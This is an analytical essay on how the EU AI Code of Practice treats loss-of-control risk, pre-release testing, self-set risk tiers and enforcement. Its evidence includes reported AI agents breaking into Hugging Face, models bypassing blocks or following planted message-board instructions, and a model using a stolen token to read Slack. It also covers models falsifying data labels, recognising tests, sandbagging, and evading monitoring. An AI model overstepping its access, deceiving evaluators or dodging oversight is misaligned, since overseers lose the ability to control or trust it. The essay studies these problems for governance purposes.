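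The Code has no exception for models under test, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to suspend their most powerful models, and that its sponsors cited the break-in as an example. But developers would have to report a loss of control only if it happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the incident that the sponsors cited might be exempt from reporting.

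### Is the category speculative?

Hugging Face had opposed this category long before the agents attacked the company. In its comments on the first draft, it called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". It thought careless commercial use of immature AI was much more likely to cause harm, such as a global outage from faulty AI-written code. In March 2025, it called the category "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. It dismissed most of the evidence the drafters cited, arguing that the research came mainly from companies that benefit when their models seem powerful and that it described those models too much like people.

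Hugging Face's practical objection was that no provider could prove it had done enough about a risk that scientists hadn't agreed on. Large companies could run tests that looked relevant, but small open developers couldn't, because they depend on shared and established methods. Hugging Face proposed moving the category to the secondary list, at least until the Code's next review in two years.

The drafters replied mainly by invoking the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before the science is complete. The second draft cited the principle's source in the EU treaties, Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is about environmental policy. The final Code drops the citation but keeps the principle, and applies it particularly to systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed because there isn't enough good data.

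This is a better answer to the complaint about consensus than to the one about speculation. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), an EU court upheld a precautionary ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but ruled that such a measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk. The Code is less strict than a ban, since a provider that assesses the risk and finds it acceptable can release its model. But it still needs some evidence that the danger is real, and in early 2025 most of the evidence came from artificial experiments.

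The evidence is much stronger now. Sixteen months after Hugging Face compared the category to science fiction, agents organised themselves without permission and attacked the company for reasons of their own. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called it "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). He took it as proof that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

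The break-in makes it very hard to argue that loss of control has no plausible mechanism. But it doesn't show that humans could permanently lose control of a model, the scenario that most worries supporters of the category. Because OpenAI had missed warning signs, the break-in also partly supports Hugging Face's view that careless use of immature AI is the more immediate danger.

Hugging Face's other objections have held up better. Stix and colleagues and Chin and colleagues both found that researchers still don't agree on a definition of loss of control. It is also still unclear how a small developer could prove that it has done enough. To reconstruct what happened in July, the investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning, which OpenAI chose to give them.

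## Can loss of control be tested for before a model is released?

Testing before release can only partly assess the risk of loss of control. Testers can measure many of the abilities a model would need to escape human control, but have much more trouble establishing whether it would use them. The most capable models also often detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A company may use a model internally for months before the Code requires a full assessment.

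### Abilities and tendencies

In a cyberattack or a biological attack, a human usually intends the harm, so a provider can learn a lot about the risk just from what its model is able to do. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so the provider also has to find out what the model tends to do, such as deceiving its supervisors or resisting changes to its goals. The relevant abilities are those the model could use without permission, such as working unsupervised for days, copying itself to another computer or automating AI research.

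Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would succeed in half of its attempts to break out of its isolated environment, and that it makes an attempt in one task out of 100,000. A company that gives it a million tasks a day could expect five breakouts a day:

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 5

A model would break out only if it had both the ability and the tendency to do so. But a test with 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of including even one attempt to break out.

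A model that completes a task once has shown that it can do it. If it fails, testers can give it more time, better tools or extra training until they are fairly confident that it can't. Tendencies are harder to test because testers need to know how often the model does something and in which situations, and they can't try every situation. The test itself may also change the model's behaviour. Testers can encourage a model to do its best at hacking, but they can't make it behave as though nobody were watching just by asking it to.

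The Code gives more weight to a model's capabilities than to its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. In the text published by the European Commission, providers must define their risk tiers by capabilities and "may additionally incorporate" propensities. A provider could therefore set its tiers for loss of control without measuring any propensities. That is reasonable for a model too weak to escape control, but much less reasonable for one that already has most of the capabilities needed to do so.

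### What public benchmarks cover

Developers have long reported their models' scores on public benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how many benchmark questions test anything on the Code's list of capabilities and propensities. It covered 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Leading developers used five of them, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, truthfulness and social bias. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of very difficult questions.

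Experts first labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the one that agreed best with the experts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the whole collection. The researchers decided for themselves which capabilities and propensities belong to each risk category, since the Code doesn't. For loss of control, they found:

| What the questions test | Number of questions |
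|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent or values | 813 |
| Power-seeking and harmful pursuit of goals | 15 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| **Total** | **844** |

Those 844 questions make up 0.4% of the collection, and even that share overstates how much of it tests for loss of control. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, not whether it acts on them. Without these 813, 31 questions remain, or about one in 6,300.

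The percentages depend on what the researchers counted. More than half of the collection appears to be practice questions that accompany MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and developers don't normally report scores on those. Excluding them wouldn't change the three zeros.

A written exam can hardly show whether a model can copy itself, but more suitable tests already existed. METR had released RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, in November 2024, and AISI had published RepliBench, which tests the skills needed for self-replication, in April 2025. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests. They do show that a provider could run all six benchmarks and still know almost nothing about loss of control.

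### Newer tests

Since the study appeared in August 2025, developers have published tests that are much more relevant. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes five that OpenAI used in November 2026 to measure how well its models could do AI research. In one, the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and must find out what went wrong. In another, it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's own framework. It is the first model OpenAI has released at that level. Mowshowitz doubted that the tests alone gave a full picture, but thought they were good enough when combined with experience from internal use.

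OpenAI also has new tests of tendencies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks a command as unsafe | Retrying the command or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or an access barrier | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
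| A very hard hacking task has a tempting shortcut | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI designed the hacking test after the Hugging Face break-in. It took some of the hardest tasks from the benchmark its agents were working on at the time and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure. A model that attacked this infrastructure would be cheating.

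All four situations are artificial, so OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took an access token from a running service and used it without permission to read Slack messages.

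These results suggest that Astra oversteps its authority less often than its predecessor. Serious flags occurred in only 0.063% of tasks, but at that rate a million similar tasks would produce about 630.

### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a tester that it thought it was being tested and would prefer both sides to be honest about it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that similar behaviour appeared in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic researchers checked whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour by suppressing internal representations associated with fake or suspicious content. In some cases the model then misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness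 explained only part of its improvement over them.

A year later, Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Transformer adds that Astra may be aware of being tested more often than these figures show, because it puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models.

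Apollo's conclusion also reflected the limited time for testing. According to OpenAI, the testing lasted three days, while the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of being aware it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. He suspects that the newer model also recognised some biology tests and, consciously or not, did worse on them as a result. The evidence for this is circumstantial and rests on one outside evaluator's finding of large improvements in biology.

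Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because it may take risks in what it thinks is a harmless simulation that it would avoid in reality. AISI faced this problem when it simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but it also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks. It was reluctant to dismiss the attacks because other companies' models had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before overstepping their limits.

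OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers instructed it to.

### What "minimising deception" can mean

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires providers to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations". Its main example is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Sonnet 4.5 posed a different problem by behaving unusually well. Anthropic didn't think the model was trying to fool anyone and suspected that recognising a test made it focus more on its ethical principles.

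A model that is more careful in tests than in ordinary use could count as deceptive under the Code, even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The glossary in the European Commission's text defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", and this part of the definition doesn't mention intent. Whatever the reason for the difference, the model's developers will form a false belief about it. The Code separately lists a model's ability to know that it is being evaluated as a possible source of systemic risk, so a provider should at least measure that ability.

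Because the requirement uses the word "minimise", a provider can meet it without eliminating awareness. For example, it can make its tests more realistic, or check whether the results change when it excludes runs in which the model mentioned a test. OpenAI did both with the replayed coding tasks. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

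This result is the most reassuring, but it can't rule out that a model recognises a test without ever putting that into words. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic raised the same problem in its 2026 Risk Report. The company's measures of awareness are imperfect, and its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. A provider could therefore use the best available methods, as the Code requires, and still not know how its model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

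### When a model works for the grade

Some models also reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which OpenAI calls metagaming. The company tracks this during training and in tests. Metagaming became slightly more common during GPT-6 Astra's training, as it had during GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which a model does this much like a test whose questions were in its training data.

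OpenAI separately measures cases in which such reasoning seems to change the model's behaviour and so undermine the test. It uses another model to identify these cases from the reasoning, but acknowledges that this can't establish cause and effect.

A model may also break the rules of a test to reach the right answer. Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reports that when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to. This led it to correct answers, so a test that checked only the answers could have missed the violations.

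Appendix 3.2 doesn't clearly cover a model's reasoning about how it is graded during training, because it refers only to deception during evaluations. But the Code's definition of loss of control includes self-reasoning as a possible cause, so a provider with evidence of such reasoning should include it in its assessment. If a model behaves well only because it expects a reward, training may improve its test results without changing how it would act when nobody is grading it. A provider that checked only the model's answers would probably miss this. A model that thinks about its grader hasn't necessarily done anything harmful, though.

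### Control can be lost before release

The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test, and a pre-release assessment may come too late to prevent harm at that stage. The Code does require some earlier precautions. If the lighter tests at trigger points give worrying results, signatories must investigate further or carry out a full assessment. They must also isolate their models to make it harder for a model to copy itself out of secure storage, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

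But the lighter tests "need not adhere to Appendix 3", according to the European Commission's text, so they are exempt from the requirements to minimise deception, bring out a model's full abilities and use outside evaluators. The exemption keeps frequent testing practical. It also lets a company give a new model access to its code and computers on much weaker evidence than it would need to sell the model.

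Providers that haven't signed the Code may have even fewer duties before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an unreleased general-purpose model can remain outside the Act if its developer uses it only internally and doesn't build it into a system that the developer puts into service. The Act refers to placing such models on the market, but not to putting them into service. On this interpretation, the Act could apply to a fairly weak AI system that a company uses in-house, but not to the company's most powerful unreleased model.

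The Commission narrows this gap by saying that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but only if the model is essential to a service for others. That might include a model that helps run a public chatbot but exclude one that only runs experiments for the company's next model. Once a company releases a model, it must also assess risks from the model's development, but any harm from that stage will already have happened.

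Developers can check models more strictly before using them internally. After the break-in, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, and access is then restricted for a period. Its monitoring system now alerts people who can stop the model's work. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that the company also paused some model development and told two members of Congress that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities".

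Internal use could undermine later tests. In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model working as a researcher might alter evaluation code or results, or give misleading accounts of its experiments. Either might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If nobody noticed, the company might rely on a faulty test when deciding whether to release the next model.

### What agents add

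Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. The Act tacitly assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people can divide responsibility for it neatly. But an agent can choose its own steps, use outside tools and work for long periods with little supervision.

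The main example is a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its offices. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. In the second, an improved version did much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The losses were trivial, but they showed that the second trial was a poor guide to how the system would handle much the same task with different people.

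Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its authority at each step, and that the steps are independent. A task with 20 steps then has a 2% chance of at least one violation, and a task with 1,000 steps has a 63% chance. Testing only short tasks would greatly underestimate the problem. Human approval can help, but only if a human is there to give it. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission and then sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

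Testing one agent at a time can't show what many copies will do together. OpenAI now looks for signs that agents may try to contact one another. In its hacking test, 43% of sampled GPT-5.6 Sol runs included speculation about other agents, compared with under 4% for GPT-6 Astra. The company says these measurements don't cover communication between agents working for the same user in the same software, though it had noticed such communication in internal testing.

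The Code deals with agents better than the Act does. Providers must test a model with the kinds of tools it is likely to be used with, and consider the software that others may build around it. The Code also lists collusion, conflict and other interactions between AI models as sources of risk. But Gardhouse and colleagues' criticism that regulators monitor agents only intermittently applies to the Code as well. For example, a provider may have to update its Model Report when its model is given a new tool, but it may never learn that a customer has connected the model to a payment system.

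### What a clean result supports

A test that finds no danger is most useful when it measures an ability. If skilled testers with enough time and good tools can't get a model to copy itself, the provider has a strong argument that the model won't do so by accident, whatever its tendencies. The argument weakens when someone gives the model a new tool, and it gets harder to make as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in September that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models become more capable, according to Bensinger.

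When a test finds no sign of a tendency, it supports a much weaker conclusion. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the infrastructure that OpenAI had planted in its hacking test. AISI ran simulations to look for much the same fault, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for simulated open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. A provider that had run only OpenAI's test might have thought that the tendency had disappeared. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised its system card to emphasise that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other situations.

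Even in a perfectly realistic test, a model that completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks. Larger tests reduce this uncertainty, but they don't help if the model always detects that it is being tested.

A provider can justifiably state in its Model Report that a model overstepped its authority less often than its predecessor in the situations tested, but it can't infer from those tests alone that people will keep control of the model. If the model already has the relevant abilities, the case for release also has to rest on measures that would still work if the tests were wrong, such as isolation, limited permissions and people who can stop the model in time.

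## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The provider decides first. Under Commitment 4 of the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and may proceed only if the model meets them. The AI Office can disagree with a provider's conclusion, but neither the AI Act nor the Code sets a limit on acceptable risk that it could cite.

### What the provider has to justify

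The text published by the European Commission requires a provider to set capability tiers for the four specified risks, explain how it will use them to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this keeps the risks acceptable. The provider's Framework must also describe in general terms which safeguards each tier requires. If outsiders such as governments influence the decision to proceed, the Framework must explain how.

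A provider whose model reaches a tier can still decide that the remaining risk is low enough, once it has the safeguards for that tier. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, only the tiers have to be measurable. A provider could set a precise test score at which a model enters a tier, and then argue in ordinary prose that its safeguards are good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code, overstates the measure by paraphrasing it as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk".

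The Code also leaves open whether a provider may consider a model's benefits when justifying its release. The second draft encouraged companies to do so. The final Measure 4.1 doesn't mention benefits, and the Act defines risk only by the probability and severity of harm, but neither clearly rules out considering them.

### What the second draft asked for

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required companies to set, for every risk, a tier at which it would be unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Companies would define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on which level of risk was unacceptable. If nobody yet knew how to manage a tier safely, the company would have to say so where appropriate.

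Even then, the drafters didn't propose a number. But the final requirement, to define a tier the model hasn't reached, is easier to meet than a requirement to define a tier the company calls unacceptable. Suppose one company's next cyber tier begins when a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks, and another's begins at 90%. A model that solves 70% has reached the next tier at the first company but not at the second, and both companies may be following the Code. With a common scale, the AI Office could easily see which company was more lenient. Now it has to work that out from different tests and definitions.

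The AI Office could still narrow the gap by issuing guidance on acceptable risk. Signatories accept in the Code's preamble that they must interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so this guidance would affect how they apply Commitment 4.

### The tiers that companies have written

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal compliance and a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it assesses all four of the Code's categories under its Frontier Compliance Framework. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the Framework it wrote for the Code, and its older Preparedness Framework remains its voluntary policy.

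*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's single framework. The framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks earlier.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
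| Cyber offence | Two tiers; the higher is for models that run whole operations alone and develop new techniques | Three tiers; the highest includes models that find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by themselves | A critical level for help with attacks that adds severe expected harm |
| CBRN | Two thresholds: helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and replacing rare experts in developing new ones | Three tiers with similar boundaries; the upper two focus on biological and chemical threats | A critical level for help with weapons that adds severe expected harm |
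| Loss of control | Assessed together with sabotage by AI | Three tiers based on autonomy and the ability to evade monitoring, mostly "exploratory" | Mainly levels for models that could greatly accelerate AI research |
| Harmful manipulation | Added to the compliance framework after December 2025 | No tier defined | A critical level for misuse that substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
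| What a tier triggers | Stronger security and limits on deployment | Safeguards tailored to the model; no release if the remaining risk is too high | For critical levels, a review of the detailed case for safety before launch |

The clearest omission is that OpenAI has not published a risk tier for manipulation. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. That may well be true, but manipulation is one of the Code's four categories, and the Code lets providers use criteria other than tiers only for risks outside them. OpenAI may have defined a tier in the full Framework that it gives the AI Office. If not, it doesn't meet Measure 4.1 for manipulation.

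OpenAI's biological and chemical tiers measure how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed baseline is useful because, if it moved with the market, each new model would look harmless once its rivals were equally dangerous.

It is harder to judge whether the tiers are measurable. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores would suggest that a model had reached a tier, but its public summary doesn't give those scores, and the final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, says the company's frameworks help turn principles into decisions about risk and safeguards. It doesn't give an acceptable level of risk or mention the missing tier.

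xAI did publish numbers. Its framework of August 2025 accepted a model that lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, and that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about weapons. These limits are easy to check but hard to connect to any amount of harm, and both measure what a model tends to do, whereas the Code requires tiers based on what it can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), xAI also argued that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A company that reasons this way can exceed its own limit and release the model anyway.

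### What happened when a model reached the top tier

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet that threshold. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and containment before releasing the model in September.

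The threshold worked as a warning. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, which is stricter than waiting for proof. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had specified safeguards for the lower "High" threshold but not yet for "Critical". OpenAI therefore had to decide what would make a model that might be "Critical" acceptable when it already had one and wanted to release it.

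The episode also creates a problem under the Code, because Measure 4.1 requires a cyber tier that the model has not reached. The third and highest cyber tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, has the same definition as the Critical threshold. If Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI would have to define a fourth, describing a hacking ability beyond breaking into many well-protected systems unaided.

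### Did the Code lead the industry or follow it?

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests the drafters were largely writing down what parts of the industry had already promised to do.

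It is weaker evidence about what companies actually did, because five out of more than a dozen is a minority and a passage can be relevant to a measure without meeting it. Stelling and colleagues caution that their report doesn't indicate legal compliance.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues the opposite. When the Code appeared, no company's framework covered all four categories. Companies also typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the risk itself.

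The companies' later changes support AI Frontiers on the choice of categories. Google DeepMind added manipulation two months after the Code's publication, and described the danger of misaligned models as interference with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is almost exactly the Code's wording. Anthropic's first compliance framework for California's SB 53, published in December 2025, left manipulation out, but the framework included it by July 2026. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary policy in 2025 and has now added manipulation to its legal one. Google DeepMind had already been studying manipulation and might have added it anyway, but it's unlikely that all three companies would have done so within a year without the Code. The method of assigning safeguards to capability tiers, however, came from the companies.

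### Forecasting the next tier

A provider must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The second draft required estimates for every tier not yet reached, along with the warning signs the company expected to see first. OpenAI's public summary contains no dates, though the full Framework must include them.

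Small differences in assumptions can change such a forecast a lot. Suppose a provider's best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert two hours, and the next tier begins at 16 hours. Reaching that tier requires three doublings, which would take two years at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, but about 14 months at its revised estimate of 4.7 months. If the revised estimate is right, a company that planned its safeguards around the earlier one would be ten months late.

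The Code lets providers use forecasts that they have made together, and the Signatory Taskforce discussed pooled forecasts in 2026. Pooling would tell the AI Office something that no single company can. If each of five companies has a 20% chance of passing the next tier within six months, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The chances aren't independent, because companies use similar methods and copy one another's advances, so the true figure would probably be lower. Pooling also works only if "the next tier" means roughly the same thing at each company. The drafters abandoned a common scale, so the five forecasts are about five different thresholds and can't simply be combined. Companies might also hesitate to share an honest date, since it would show competitors how far along they are.

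### The case against self-set tiers

Critics object that companies are assessing their own risks. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider chooses the calculation method that gives it the lightest duties. They are writing about AI systems, whose providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk rules by rating the risk as low. A model provider has a similar incentive to set the next risk tier so that its next model falls just below it.

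Gasiola and colleagues also point out that the Act never explains how to combine probability with severity. A risk with a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing ten people and a risk with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing a million people both have an expected toll of one death a year. A provider that put severity first, as Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies, would treat the second as far worse. For catastrophic risks, this choice could matter more than any test result, and the Code leaves it to the provider.

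A related complaint is that companies get too little help with risk assessments. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found detailed requirements for how the assessments are structured but not enough guidance on carrying them out. The Code is also easy to misread. The paper itself describes the Code's "trigger points" as legal thresholds of computing power, but each provider chooses its own and can base them on time or user access instead.

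A framework can also have every required part and still be inadequate. METR (2025) published a free template, based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

### The case for them

Defenders reply that the tiers are useful because they are written in advance. CSET accepts that providers choose how much risk to tolerate, but argues that fixing the criteria beforehand stops them from becoming more tolerant when a release is close. A manager who wants to launch a model that fails the criteria would have to break a written rule, rather than just decide that the results look fine.

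This protection is weaker than it sounds, because the Code doesn't require a provider to finalise its Framework until two weeks before release, when the provider may already have seen most of the test results. It can also move a tier later by revising the Framework, as long as it explains the change in a changelog and shows the AI Office the new version within five business days. Voluntary policies change often too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 by July.

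Competition also puts pressure on companies to accept more risk. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if acceptable risk depends on what competitors do, the least careful company can lower the standard for everyone. The Frontier Governance Framework has no clause allowing this kind of adjustment.

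The better argument for letting providers set their own risk tiers is that the alternatives are worse for now. A legal limit on capabilities would be easy to measure but would soon be out of date, as several hacking tests already are. A limit on harm, such as a maximum chance of a mass-casualty attack, would stay meaningful for decades, but nobody could reliably show whether a model met it. Providers that set their own tiers can at least replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law.

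This does not mean that the provider should have the last word. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's proposal to require developers to test their models and to let governments stop a dangerous release. Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks leaves out manipulation but includes automated AI research, which the Code made part of loss of control.

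### How aviation and nuclear power got their numbers

EU rules require a failure that could destroy a large airliner to be "extremely improbable". The EU's aviation safety agency interprets this as less than one in a billion per flight hour, and its guidance explains the figure. Historically, there had been about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these accidents involved failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the allowance equally among them:

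(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The first two figures came from accident records. The guidance calls the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary. So a number can be useful without being purely scientific, as long as it starts from a real accident rate.

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

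That calculation is much less reliable for AI safeguards than for metal parts, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were independent. But a criminal can look for a wording that gets past both, then reuse it and share it with others.

Nuclear regulators have less data and rely more on models. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. The baseline risk came from mortality statistics, but choosing 0.1% was a political judgement about how much extra danger people should have to accept. The commission also uses a target of no more than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years of operation. Worldwide, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima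 damaged five cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Regulators can tell that the worldwide record is worse than the US target because they know how many reactors have run and how many have failed.

A public limit doesn't remove the problem of self-assessment either. Boeing did much of the safety analysis for its 737 MAX itself, under powers delegated by the US regulator, and misjudged how pilots would respond when a new flight-control system malfunctioned. Two crashes killed 346 people. The regulator had set the standard but still depended on Boeing to show that the aircraft met it.

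For AI, the nearest equivalent to flight hours is the number of tasks models carry out, which the companies know. A regulator could set a maximum rate per task for failures that happen often enough to count, such as agents using access that nobody gave them. It couldn't do the same for an engineered epidemic, because none has ever happened.

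## How does the AI Office enforce these obligations?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from a provider, test its model, order changes and, through the Commission, impose fines. By early December it had publicly used only its power to demand information, starting with letters to more than 30 companies in August. How much further it can go depends partly on the unsettled legal questions of whether the Act applies to models still in testing and whether a company can be fined for misjudging a risk that the law defines loosely.

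### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep, along with any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, which publishes law-firm briefings, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model in the stricter class to investigate a systemic risk, even if the provider has answered every question. The provider must give access through a software interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the procedural rules, which entered into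 force on 10 August. These rules cover how the Commission selects experts and a company's rights to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a withdrawal may achieve little if the company switches to another model. Pandit suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem.

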